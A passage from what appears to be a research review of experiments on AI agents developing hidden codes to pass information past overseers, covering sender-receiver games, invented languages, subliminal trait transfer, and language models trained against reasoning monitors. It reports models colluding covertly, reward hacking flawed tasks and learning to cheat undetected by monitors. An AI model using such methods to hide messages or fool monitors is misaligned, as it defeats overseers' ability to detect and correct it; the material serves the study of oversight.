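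Six of the nine model pairings finished above chance over 15 games each, and Sol paired with itself did best at 95%. Accuracy also depended on which model sent and which received. In a separate set of 30 games with Sonnet as sender and Sol as receiver, final accuracy was 64.7%. When they swapped roles, it was exactly 25%, because Sonnet made the same guess on every final check. Two more sets of 30 games with Sonnet as sender and the same settings gave 53.3% and 49.2%, so small differences between pairings that played only 15 games each mean little.

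The agents needed feedback to learn the code. In 20 games between Sol agents, accuracy reached 53.8% after eight rounds. The experimenters then continued each game in two versions, one with further feedback and one without. By round 24, accuracy had risen to 87.5% with feedback but only to 58.1% without it, even though the agents kept exchanging messages. The difference of 29.4 percentage points has a 95% interval of 17.2 to 41.6.

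False feedback didn't help either. In games with a Sonnet sender and a Sol receiver, Dineen and colleagues replaced the true scores with scores drawn at random from earlier rounds. Final accuracy was 24.0%, compared with 53.3% with true scores. The agents saw successes and failures in both conditions, but only the true scores reflected what they had just done.

Both agents also needed their histories. Sol pairs reached 94.7% accuracy when both agents kept them, 38.8% when the experimenters kept clearing the sender's, and 24.7% when they kept clearing the receiver's. A sender without a history tended to pick the sentence whose position in the shuffled list matched the payload's number, so its sentence for a given payload kept changing. The list started at 1, so payload 0 had no matching position, and the sender chose the same sentence for it in 79 of 80 final checks. That gave the receiver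 one dependable signal, which probably explains why these pairs stayed above chance.

After eight rounds, the Sol pairs were at 53.8%, compared with 71.4% for the simplest elimination rule. The rule has an easier task because it is built on the assumption that there is a code, and its sender never changes that code. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much time two agents lose when they have to discover the game and adapt to each other at the same time.

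### What the agents expect before they start

The weather sentences showed that two models may favour the same code without any contact. Dineen and colleagues used four sets of sentences to test how much this helps in games that openly allowed signalling. For each set, they fixed the sender either to the code that both roles favoured or to one that contradicted it. They then ran eight games for each code, and in every game a fresh receiver learned from feedback.

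The table gives the receiver's accuracy before any feedback and its average over the first four rounds.

| Subject of the sentences | Favoured code, before play | Contrary code, before play | Favoured code, early average | Contrary code, early average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 100% | 0% | 95.7% | 34.2% |
| Time of day | 96.9% | 0% | 99.6% | 26.4% |
| Compass directions | 59.4% | 18.8% | 57.2% | 47.7% |
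| Inspection report | 25.0% | 31.3% | 48.4% | 48.8% |

Over the same early rounds, the simple elimination rule averages 37.3%, and the version that uses the one-to-one constraint averages 48.3%. With weather and time of day, the receiver did far better than either rule when the sender followed the expected order, but worse than a learner with no expectations when the sender contradicted that order. The handicap was temporary, and feedback had corrected it by round eight for the weather sentences.

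The inspection sentences are the same four that the agents used in the main sentence-choosing game. With these sentences, the favoured code gave the receiver no advantage, so shared expectations probably explain little of the 95% that Sol pairs reached in that game. But the instructions differed, and agents that know they should coordinate may draw on different expectations from agents that don't.

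Learning was much harder with more messages. Dineen and colleagues extended the list of weather sentences to 16 and then 64, and shifted the natural order by half the list. With 16 sentences, the receiver's accuracy under the shifted code rose from 3.1% to 68.8% in 24 rounds. With 64, it rose from zero to only 3.1%. Only 24 of the 64 sentences came up during play, and the receiver never correctly decoded any of the others in the final checks. It had apparently learned about individual sentences without finding the shift, which would have let it decode them all.

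### Writing freely under orders of confidentiality

In the incident game, the sender writes its own summaries and is told to withhold the finding that earns the team its score. Unlike in the sentence-choosing game, both agents know how scoring works.

The table compares the five senders, each of which played ten games with Sol as the receiver.

| Sender | Final accuracy | Final summaries delivered |
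|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10.0% |

The average for Opus is misleading because its games varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. Sonnet's result contrasts with the sentence-choosing game, where Sol could often decode Sonnet's choices. Every sentence on the list in that game was acceptable, but in the incident game Sonnet had to write acceptable wording itself and rarely did. A model that can take part in a code may therefore still fail to develop one when it has to write the messages.

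Once a code existed, the receiver needed only a short history of past rounds to use it. When Dineen and colleagues repeated the final decisions with only the last eight rounds in the receiver's history, accuracy was 95.6% with Sol's summaries and 96.2% with Terra's. Using 16 rounds worked as well as using all 60.

Earlier versions of the experiment suggest that this success depends on the details of the game. In the first, the sender was allowed to signal through its wording, and all seven games between Sol agents produced a working code within 40 rounds. In the next, the sender was ordered to keep the value confidential, and only two of 20 games met the same standard after 60 rounds. Dineen and colleagues had also changed the public report, the monitor and the feedback to the sender, so the drop can't be attributed to the order alone. They then based the incident game on the confidential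 version, and all ten Sol games succeeded despite a similar order. An order of confidentiality is therefore not enough to stop Sol from forming a code, but the near-perfect result came from a design that followed a much less successful one.

In the incident game, the sender sees which connection the receiver blocked, which may help a code form. If the sender writes a summary for payload 1 and the receiver answers 3, the sender learns how the receiver interprets that wording and can use the same wording for payload 3 later. In the sentence-choosing game, it would learn only that the answer was wrong. Dineen and colleagues didn't test the incident game without this information, so its effect is unknown.

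### How an agent stores what it has learned

Dineen and colleagues gave their agents a plain log of past rounds. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) asked whether other kinds of memory would help. GPT-5.4 mini played both sender and receiver, with no overseer. The sender used a few arbitrary symbols to describe one of eight objects that differed in colour, shape and size. The receiver chose among four candidates, so chance was again 25%. The researchers told both agents to develop consistent codes and showed them the correct object after every round.

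All agents could see the last 20 rounds. Four of the five designs added some lasting memory. The table gives each design's average accuracy over three 200-round games with 27 possible messages.

| Lasting memory | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared table of past successes | 72.0% | 82.7% |
| None | 40.0% | 66.0% |
| Private notebook, rewritten every round | 55.3% | 65.3% |
| Private list of ten entries | 39.3% | 52.7% |
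| Private list with a general note | 50.0% | 46.0% |

The software compiled the shared table from successful rounds, and both agents could read it. The table partly filled the role of an outside learner, because it gave both agents the same record of what each message had meant. Pairs with this table were ahead from the first 50 rounds.

Agents with private lists did worse than agents with no lasting memory. The lists accumulated outdated and contradictory entries, which the agents had no procedure for removing. The general note was meant to hold insights about the code as a whole, but it soon just repeated the instructions.

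Notebooks helped more when the number of possible messages changed. With 25 messages, pairs with notebooks reached 86.7%, compared with 74.7% for pairs that had only the recent rounds. With 64 messages, the figures were 76.0% and 58.0%. In single games with 64 messages, agents without notebooks got 52% right whether their log showed the last 20 rounds or the last 40, while a pair with notebooks got 94% right with a log of ten. Talebirad and colleagues conclude that the agents need to record conventions in a lasting form, since any convention that exists only in the log disappears when its rounds drop out.

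Having exactly as many messages as objects was a disadvantage. With eight messages for eight objects, both kinds of agent averaged 54.2%, and individual games tended either to succeed or to stall. If a sender uses the same message for two objects early on, it can repair the code only by finding the one unused message, whereas with spare messages it could pick any unused one. Ordinary language offers many spare wordings, which may make repairs easier but also gives the receiver more to keep track of.

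Notebooks also led some senders to keep reassigning messages to different objects, which made the receiver's earlier experience useless. In the games with 27 messages, pairs with notebooks fell from 76.7% in rounds 101–150 to 65.3% in the last 50. Most senders also used six or fewer distinct messages for the eight objects. The receivers decoded these messages nearly as well as any fixed mapping from messages to objects could, so the senders were the main weakness. In Dineen and colleagues' Sol and Sonnet pairs, by contrast, some senders became consistent before their receivers did.

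These results come from one model and very few games. Talebirad and colleagues ran most settings only once and describe the findings as indicative.

### What each design reveals to the learner

The experiments differ in how much information the agents or their optimisers receive after a round, and in whether the sender is supposed to communicate.

| Experiment | Who works out the code | What the receiver's side learns from a wrong guess | Sender's instructions |
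|---|---|---|---|
| Mathew and colleagues, second-hand | Outside learner models | Labelled results | Not given in these accounts |
| Anand and colleagues | One optimiser per agent, helped by the agent's own record | Only that it was wrong | Communicate the object |
| Talebirad and colleagues | Each agent separately | The right answer | Communicate the object |
| Dineen and colleagues, ready-made sentences | Each agent separately | Only that it was wrong | Keep the value confidential |
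| Dineen and colleagues, incident game | Each agent separately | Only that it was wrong | Keep the finding confidential |

Lack of feedback does not seem to be the main limit. The agents of Talebirad and colleagues saw every right answer and were told to build a code, but in the settings that the team repeated, their accuracy averaged at most 87% after 200 rounds. Sol pairs reached 95% after 24 rounds with one bit of feedback per round and no instruction to communicate. The comparison is loose, because Talebirad and colleagues used a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, and gave it eight objects to name instead of four.

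Within single experiments, the choice of model also seems to matter a great deal. The five senders in the incident game performed very differently with the same kind of feedback, and Anand and colleagues succeeded consistently only after changing the model behind the receiver's optimiser. None of these teams gave the same pair of models the right answers in one condition and withheld them in another, so how much the answers help language models remains unmeasured.

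## Does it matter whether sender and receiver are the same model?

Two copies of the same model tend to make the same choices, which should help them converge on a code. The same tendency could help an overseer built on that model decipher the code. The strength of each effect depends on what the sender and receiver have in common, which can range from identical weights to little more than the ability to use English.

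### Five degrees of kinship

| Kinship | Starting weights | Updates during training | Expectations about messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights for both roles | Same | Each update changes both roles | Same throughout |
| Two copies trained apart | Same | Separate | Same at first, then free to diverge |
| One frozen model in two contexts | Same | None | Same, apart from the effect of each prompt |
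| Related models, such as two from one family | Sometimes a common ancestor | Separate or none | Partly shared |
| Unrelated models | Different | Separate or none | Whatever similar training text has taught both |

The two-payload game from the discussion of gradient training shows why shared updates could help. Accuracy there is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\sigma\rho}{2}$, with $\sigma$ for the sender's dependence on the payload and $\rho$ for the receiver's dependence on the message. Suppose that sharing weights forces the two numbers to have the same value $x$. Then

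$$J = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{x^2}{2}, \qquad \frac{dJ}{dx} = x$$

If the sender and receiver have separate weights and both numbers are at $x$, the slope for each is only $x/2$. The shared number grows twice as fast for the same step size because it receives the updates for both roles. Sharing also prevents the two roles from starting out favouring opposite codes. Growth is still slow at first, because the slope is close to zero when $x$ is.

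Language models don't tie the sender and receiver roles together this tightly. Writing a message for a payload and recovering a payload from a message are different tasks, and a training update that improves one may not improve the other. *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning From Raw Visual Input* (Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas, 2018) deliberately linked the two roles. Each agent used one network for both speaking and listening, and when it spoke, it chose messages that it would understand as a listener. The two agents took turns in each role, so whatever an agent learned as a listener also changed how it spoke. Because the agents communicated openly, the experiment doesn't show whether such a link would help a pair hide anything.

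Frozen copies have no updates to share, but they can start with the same expectations. *For Your Eyes Only* compares these to focal points, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for options that stand out so clearly that people choose them without consulting each other. For example, Sol senders and receivers favoured the same order for the weather sentences.

### Matching images in an invented language

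*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) measured how well frozen models agree on a code without practice. The models were GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL-72B and Pixtral-12B, which accept images as well as text. The sender and receiver saw the same ten images in different orders. The sender described one image and the receiver had to pick it out, so random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The sender's instructions were to invent a language that the receiver would understand but an uninformed overseer would not.

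In one condition, the receiver got the sender's lexicon, the list of invented terms and their meanings. In the other, the receiver had to invent its own lexicon from the same images. The overseer always ran on the same model as the receiver. It got the images and the message but was not told about the invented language, so it read the message as ordinary English. The table gives the results for images of flags. Each figure is an average over 300 rounds, with a standard error of at most 2.9 percentage points.

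| Sender | Receiver | Receiver has sender's lexicon | Receiver invents its own | Overseer on receiver's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 98% | 71% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | Qwen | 94% | 43% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | Pixtral | 88% | 22% | 12% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 72% | 59% | 26% |
| Qwen | GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 46% |
| Qwen | Pixtral | 60% | 18% | 17% |
| Pixtral | Pixtral | 80% | 62% | 22% |
| Pixtral | GPT-4o | 63% | 29% | 34% |
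| Pixtral | Qwen | 78% | 32% | 24% |

Carmeli and colleagues also used everyday photographs and computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. Averaged over all three kinds of image, receivers that invented their own lexicon were right 56% of the time when the sender was the same model and 22% when it was a different one. Receivers given the sender's lexicon were right 71% and 60% of the time. Supplying the lexicon therefore removed about two thirds of the same-model advantage, which suggests that most of it came from agreeing on a lexicon.

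The overseer's results support this. Two copies of one model may notice the same features of an image, but an overseer on that model would notice them too, and same-model receivers still beat their overseers by an average of 30 percentage points. Receivers paired with a different model beat theirs by only two points, so inventing a lexicon gave them almost no advantage over reading the message as English. The main exception was Qwen reading GPT-4o's descriptions of flags.

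The agents never exchanged lexicons, so Carmeli and colleagues call this coordination spontaneous. But the experimenters asked for a covert language, and there was no reward that could have made one emerge. Many messages were not very covert. The GPT-4o overseer identified 53% of GPT-4o's flags, and 15 human participants, who also had not seen the lexicon, identified 31%.

### Isolated copies and a biased comparison

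*For Your Eyes Only* tested isolated copies of a model on a smaller problem. The sender gets two words, along with which one is the target, and writes a description of each word. A separate copy, which gets the rules but no record of earlier rounds, then picks the target. Each pair of words comes up twice, once with each word as the target, and counts as a success only if the receiver is right both times. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

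In the covert condition, the sender had to avoid obvious signals, and a separate inspector model flagged any it noticed. With flagged descriptions counted as failures, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 91.7% of 300 word pairs, Gemini 3 Flash on 64.0%, and the other five models on between 4.7% and 38.7%. Some failures had nothing to do with whether the sender and receiver agreed on a signal. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, often used up its output allowance while working out how to hide one. But for most of these models, having identical weights in sender and receiver was not enough to succeed reliably. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score may overstate how well its signals were hidden, since the inspector looked only for obvious ones.

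The paper also reports that models coordinate better with their own copies than with other models. In the covert condition, mixed pairs of Gemini 3.1 Pro, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.6 Plus succeeded on 40% to 83% of word pairs, compared with 100% for same-model pairs. But this comparison used only 30 word pairs, which the experimenters selected because all three models had succeeded on them with their own copies, so the same-model score was bound to be 100%. On the full set of word pairs, gpt-oss-120b succeeded with its own copy only 38.7% of the time.

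The results from mixed pairs show that some signals carry over between models from different developers. They don't show how much it helps for the sender and receiver to be the same model. Measuring that would require testing same-model and mixed pairs on word pairs chosen without regard to earlier success. Carmeli and colleagues' experiment avoids this selection problem and is the better evidence that copies of the same model agree more easily than different models do.

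Related models don't always succeed over repeated play either. In the incident game of Dineen and colleagues, Luna failed to signal to Sol, a related model.

### An overseer built on the same model

The overseers in the image game did not know that the sender was using an invented language. If an overseer built on GPT-4o knew this and received the same instructions as the receiver to invent a lexicon for the images, it would be in the receiver's position and should identify about 71% of GPT-4o's flags instead of 53%. If a code depends only on shared expectations, anyone with access to the same model can interpret it as the receiver does.

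Without such instructions, general ability helped the overseer more than being the same model as the sender. GPT-4o was the best overseer of GPT-4o's messages, but it also read messages from Qwen and Pixtral better than copies of those models did. This held for all three kinds of image, although the difference was sometimes small.

Anwar and colleagues found a case in which a model's relation to the sender may have mattered more than its ability. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while it solved programming problems and inserted a backdoor that a secret input would trigger. When the task was to recover the secret from this reasoning, the steganographic gap was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5, a newer model. They suggest that models from the same family may share tendencies that help them partly decode the cipher. They also mention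 that GPT-5 may have stricter guardrails, which could have made it more likely to refuse to decode the text rather than less able to do so.

An overseer built on the same model also needs whatever the pair has learned since the start, which may be in the trained weights, the receiver's history or both. In the coin-flip experiment of Anwar and colleagues, it was in the weights. In the incident game, it was in the receiver's history, which the monitor lacked even though it was a copy of Sol.

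### Traits that pass through training data

Whether the models are the same matters in a different way in subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up a trait that the output doesn't mention. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write number sequences. They removed anything that wasn't in the required numerical format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Numbers generated without the owl instruction had no such effect.

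The trait did not pass reliably between different models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain this, and the reasoning is short if the student imitates the teacher by minimising squared error. Let $\Delta_T$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix $G$ describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $G\Delta_T$. One step of imitation with step size $\alpha$ changes the student's weights by

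$$\Delta_S = \alpha\, G^{\top} G\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \alpha\, \lVert G\Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The student's weights therefore cannot move in the opposite direction to the teacher's, and they almost always move at least partly in the same direction, even if the data have nothing to do with the trait. This result depends on both models starting from the same weights and so having the same $G$. If the student started from different weights, its own matrix would replace $G^{\top}$, and the product could be positive or negative.

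This theorem doesn't rule out transfer between unrelated models, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some. The study used variants of Pythia, a small open model, that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data or both. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student in a control group. When both starting weights and data order differed, 19% did, still far more than chance would produce. Among these students, the median rise in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points when the models were the same and 0.8 when both starting weights and data order differed.

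The advantage of same-model pairs also depended on the training method. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, instead of from its number sequences, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for same-model pairs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning, in its title, to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. But Tang and colleagues also observed subliminal learning when they updated all the weights.

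These results don't show that copies of a model can signal to each other. The owl preference is the same in every message, whereas a payload changes each round, so a sender has to vary its messages to convey it. The student also had to be trained on the data. GPT-4.1 nano's preferences didn't change when Cloud and colleagues put the same number sequences in its prompt. The teacher earned no reward for passing on the trait, so there was no incentive to develop a code. If developers trained one agent on another's messages, a code might conceivably spread as the preference did, but these experiments don't test that.

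### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained sender-receiver pairs against an overseer with reinforcement learning while varying only whether the two share weights. Existing experiments change too much at once to isolate the effect of sharing weights. Abadi and Andersen trained separate networks that shared a key, while Schulz and colleagues had a copy of Qwen read a code using a written description of it. Neither experiment shows whether a sender and receiver would discover a code faster if they shared weights.

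A direct test would give every pair the same payloads, reward and overseer. In one condition, a single model would play both roles and learn from both. In another, two copies would start with identical weights, but each would learn only from its own role. A third would use models with different starting weights but the same architecture and training data, to separate the effect of how closely the models are related from differences in ability. The Pythia variants meet this last requirement, though they may be too small to write convincing messages.

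The experimenter would also have to control the number of updates. A model that plays both roles gets twice as many updates per round, so it might learn faster for that reason alone. Halving its updates would help separate this effect from the benefit of sharing weights. Each condition would need many runs, because the same settings can succeed in one run and fail in the next.

Pairing a sender from one run with a receiver from another would show where a code came from. If copies of a model rely on expectations they had at the start, the same code should recur across runs, and the new pairs should be able to communicate. If each run arrives at its own code by chance, the new pairs should do no better than guessing on average.

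Experimenters should also test the finished codes against new overseers, including a copy of the starting model, a copy of the trained sender and an unrelated model of similar ability. If only the copy of the trained sender could read the messages, a developer with access to the weights could build an effective overseer, but a customer who saw only the messages could not.

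## Does a stronger overseer prevent hidden signals or select for them?

A stronger overseer catches more codes, which should make agents use them less. But when agents learn from reward, the codes that continue to be rewarded are the ones the overseer misses. Which effect is larger depends partly on what "stronger" means, because an overseer can be strong in one respect and weak in another.

An overseer can be stronger because it sees more. In Dineen and colleagues' incident game, the monitor saw the public report and one summary at a time. With the whole message history, it might have noticed patterns that don't show in any single summary. An overseer can also watch what the receiver does after each message, as Denamganaï recommends. OpenAI monitors even more in its own training runs. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026),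 classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, and automated investigators then examine its available reasoning and its actions.

It also matters whether the overseer records a suspicious message, penalises the pair for it, blocks it or rewrites it. Some overseers learn during training, like the eavesdropper of Abadi and Andersen, while others stay fixed, like the monitor of Schulz and colleagues. An overseer present from the first round acts on half-formed codes that bring the pair little reward, whereas one introduced later faces a code that already works.

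### Deterrence and selection

The argument for deterrence is a matter of costs and benefits. Suppose that conveying the payload adds $G$ to the pair's average reward. The overseer flags coded messages with probability $q_c$ and ordinary ones with probability $q_0$, and each flag costs the pair $P$. A code is worth using only if

$$G > P\,(q_c - q_0)$$

A heavier penalty or a sharper overseer makes this condition harder to meet. If no code available to the pair meets it, the pair does best by sending ordinary messages. A penalty too small to stop a finished code may still stop a new one, because $G$ is small while the receiver is learning the code, as in the candidate-screening example.

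The argument for selection starts from the same inequality but applies it to each code separately. Suppose the pair tries two equally useful codes, each with $G = 0.3$. The overseer flags code A 50% of the time, code B 5% of the time, and ordinary messages never, and each flag carries a penalty of 1. Code A then changes the reward by $-0.20$ and code B by $+0.25$. Without an overseer, both would add 0.30, and the pair might have settled on A. With the overseer, training eliminates A and keeps B. The number of flags falls, just as it would if the overseer had deterred the pair from using any code.

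The overseer could respond by raising the penalty above 6, and B would no longer be worthwhile. But if the overseer also flags 2% of ordinary messages by mistake, the penalty has to exceed 10, and honest pairs then lose an average of 0.2 per message. A penalty therefore deters well only if the overseer rarely flags ordinary messages.

A stronger overseer should prevent hidden signals if every code the models can find is easy enough to detect, or if the pair gives up before finding one that isn't. Prevention is also more likely if the pair can earn a good reward honestly. A stronger overseer should select for hidden signals if a useful code escapes it and the pair can find that code by trial and error. An overseer that keeps learning can remove that code's advantage, but the pair may then adapt again. In the reference games of Yu and colleagues, for example, training against an adversary led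 pairs to use fewer messages with more meanings.

### The limit for an overseer that only reads

Some codes cannot be prevented by any penalty on messages. The excess flag rate $q_c - q_0$ is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of coded and ordinary messages, whatever rule the overseer uses. If the two distributions differ by $\varepsilon$ in relative entropy, this distance is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, a term that also appears in Denamganaï's limit on telling coded messages from innocent ones.

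With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the excess flag rate is at most 0.1, so the penalty must be at least 3 to cancel a gain of 0.3. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the code is perfectly secure, so an overseer that reads only messages flags coded and ordinary messages equally often, and no penalty makes the code less attractive than ordinary text.

Perfectly secure codes exist in practice. Denamganaï cites work by Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues showing that language models can support them when the two parties share a key. The limit doesn't apply to an overseer that has the key, or to one that also observes how the receiver reacts. It also doesn't imply that agents will find such a code by trial and error.

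### Watching one of two routes

*Monitoring One Channel Is Not Communication Control* (Liu and Xia, 2026) tested what happens when an overseer is introduced after a code has formed. The agents were small networks, not language models. The sender saw which of four targets was correct, and it shared a key with the receiver that the overseer could not see. The sender then chose one of eight symbols and one of two routes. The first route had no penalty and delivered 98% of messages. The second had a penalty of 0.08 per message and delivered 84%. A correct guess by the receiver earned a reward of 1.

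The pairs trained for 2,000 updates without an overseer, and 39 of 40 developed a working code. Liu and Xia then added an overseer for another 4,000 updates. In one condition, the overseer inspected 90% of messages on the first route and 5% on the second, and penalized the pair for every inspection. In two other conditions, it learned to predict the target from the messages it inspected, and penalized the pair only when its prediction was correct and it was reasonably confident. The table gives the final results for the two batches of 20 pairs.

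| Overseer | Use of the second route | Receiver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% / 13.8% | 98.8% / 97.4% |
| Fixed, mostly watches the first route | 80.1% / 70.0% | 91.1% / 91.4% |
| Learns, mostly watches the first route | 83.8% / 71.3% | 90.5% / 91.3% |
| Learns, watches both routes | 27.2% / 26.3% | 98.3% / 98.6% |
| Charges for correct guesses | 0% / 0% | 18.9% / 14.0% |

Under the fixed overseer, a pair that moves to the second route loses 0.08 in fees and about 0.1 from lower accuracy, but avoids 0.68 in charges. Most of the traffic moved, and the receiver still found the target about 91% of the time. An overseer who counted only the messages on the first route would have seen a large improvement.

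The learning overseer predicted the target correctly about 90% of the time when it mostly watched one route, and about 98% of the time when it watched both. Even then, the pairs continued to communicate. The size of the penalty may explain this. Each detection carried a penalty of 0.80 and at most 95% of messages were inspected, so the average penalty could not exceed 0.76. Using the code increased the pair's reward by about 0.73, so watching both routes roughly cancelled that gain and gave the pairs little reason to stop.

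In a separate experiment, Liu and Xia let the sender stay silent and penalised it 1.10, well above the value of the code, for sending anything. Pairs without this penalty sent messages in 73% of rounds, and pairs with it in 5%. Of the 20 penalised pairs, 18 fell completely silent, but two kept sending about half the time. The penalty applied equally to all communication, though, so it would be useless for agents that have to talk to do their work.

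When the overseer penalised correct guesses, the receiver scored below the 25% expected from chance, because being wrong on purpose had become the better strategy. Penalising the receiver's actions can therefore make it fail the task without ending the communication.

None of the 40 pairs met Liu and Xia's criteria for using the shared key to evade the overseer, even though such a code was possible. Selection favoured an existing way to escape the overseer over a better cipher. The experiment doesn't show whether the same overseers would have prevented a code if they had been present from the start, or whether agents would find a way to escape if the experimenters had not provided one.

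### Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning

Researchers have run similar tests on larger models, but with one model writing to itself. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained language models with about seven billion parameters to write out their reasoning before answering. They gave each of three tasks a flaw that let the model cheat. In programming, code that passed two visible tests earned full reward even if it failed a hidden one. In mathematics, any negative number counted as correct. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language, and any statement that compiled earned the reward, even a meaningless one.

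The monitor, another model of similar size, read the question and the reasoning but not the answer, and judged whether the model was cheating. In one condition, the model received only the task reward. In another, it also received a reward when the monitor judged that it was not cheating.

| Task | Cheating, task reward only | Monitor accuracy, task reward only | Cheating, monitor reward added | Monitor accuracy, monitor reward added |
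|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 95.7% | 92.5% | 72.0% | 28.5% |
| Mathematics | 99.1% | 31.9% | 96.9% | 6.4% |
| Lean | 85.1% | 16.0% | 98.4% | 0.8% |

In mathematics and Lean, the monitor became unreliable even when its verdict had no effect on the reward. The model wrote what looked like honest reasoning and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. These answers were negative numbers or meaningless statements, which take no working out, so the reward may have given the model no reason to keep its reasoning connected to its answer. An experimenter who finds hidden behaviour after training against a monitor therefore needs a comparison run in which the monitor doesn't affect the reward before attributing the behaviour to the monitor.

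Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward made the monitor less accurate on all three tasks. In the programming runs, the added penalty deterred some cheating for about the first 400 steps. Training then selected for cheating that evaded the monitor, and the model returned to cheating. It ended up cheating less often than without the monitor in the reward, but far more of its cheating went unnoticed. The table's figures imply that the monitor missed cheating in at most 7.5% of all answers under the task reward alone, and in at least 43.5% when the reward included its verdict.

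Honest work also succeeded most often in programming, where models rewarded only for truly correct answers succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 24% in mathematics and 34% in Lean. This fits the idea that deterrence works better when honest work is more likely to succeed, although three tasks are too few to establish it.

### What a sender cannot leave out

A single model is only partly comparable to a sender and a receiver, because it can carry out a plan to cheat without writing the plan in its reasoning. A sender gains nothing by leaving out the payload, since the receiver has no other source for it.

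A bound that Anwar, Bakker and colleagues prove makes the difference clearer. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the reasoning and $Y$ the fact that the monitor wants to know, such as whether the answer is a cheat. Let $\delta$ be the most that reading $Z$ can add to the accuracy of an ideal monitor that already knows $X$. Then

$$0 \leq \delta \leq \sqrt{2\, I(Y; Z \mid X)}$$

where $I(Y; Z \mid X)$ is the mutual information, the amount that the reasoning reveals about $Y$ beyond what the prompt reveals. If this is 0.005 nats, the natural unit of information, no monitor can gain more than ten percentage points. A single model can lower the mutual information by omitting things. A sender can lower it to zero and still inform the receiver only if the two share something that the overseer lacks, such as a key. Otherwise the information stays in the message, and the pair has to rely on the overseer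 being unable to extract it.

The team's remedy also may not carry over from one model to two. They added a reward for reasoning that made the model's own answer more predictable. With the monitor still in the reward, this raised the monitor's accuracy to 94% in mathematics, 89% in programming and 51% in Lean, and reduced cheating to 1%, 12% and 26%. But the reward measures how informative the reasoning is to the model itself, so a private code would score well. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring the information with another model, such as the monitor. If the reward were applied unchanged to a sender and receiver, it could encourage the code that an overseer wants to prevent.

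### Closing off the easiest escape

In a further experiment, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues rewarded models for solving simple equations while convincing the monitor that their answers would be wrong. A model with three billion parameters needed written reasoning to solve these equations, which makes it more like a receiver that needs a message. Its accuracy was almost 100% without monitor pressure. Under pressure, it left out steps and the monitor rejected nearly all its reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 60%.

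The team then combined the reward for informative reasoning with the monitor reward in five runs. In one, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and solved nearly all the equations. In three, it partly succeeded at both, and some of its reasoning was weakly coded. In the last, its reasoning became thoroughly illegible and it failed the task. That was the only run in which the team had told the monitor to accept reasoning that seemed incomplete, so leaving out steps no longer worked.

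The same instruction slowed evasion in a seven-billion-parameter model, but the model still eventually fooled the monitor 90% of the time. Adding the reward for informative reasoning almost fully restored the monitor's accuracy. Improving the monitor thus coincided with an attempt at a code in the smaller model and a return to readable reasoning in the larger one. The smaller model's result comes from a single run, so it shows only that selection for a code is possible. Training also directly rewarded fooling the monitor, which is a stronger incentive than a penalty for getting caught.

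### An overseer that rewrites messages

A rewriting overseer doesn't have to decide which messages are suspicious. If it keeps only the meaning $M$ of each message and never sees the payload, Denamganaï shows that the rewritten message $\Pi(Z)$ cannot tell the receiver more about the payload $Y$ than the meaning did:

$$I(Y; \Pi(Z) \mid X) \leq I(Y; M \mid X)$$

Rewriting therefore weakens established codes that depend on wording. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt in which rewriting limited the codes they had built to about three bits per kilobyte of text. Identifying one of four equally likely payloads takes two bits, so at that rate a message would need roughly 670 characters, which would fit in a long summary but not in a short remark.

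The outcome may differ when agents learn with rewriting from the start. The receiver sees only rewritten messages, so the pair earns reward only for distinctions that survive rewriting, and training selects for those distinctions even without a penalty. That may be why the one-bit codes of Mathew and colleagues, which developed under paraphrasing, usually survived it. But Roger and Greenblatt tested different codes, so timing alone may not explain the contrast. A cleaner test would give identical pairs the same rewriting overseer, some from the first round and others only after a code had formed.

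### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

If hidden signals are selected for because the overseer's verdict affects the reward, one response is to let the overseer read without influencing training. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that a model's reasoning may reveal things that its outputs are rewarded for not showing, such as an intention to misbehave. The reasoning could stop revealing them if the reward also depended on it.

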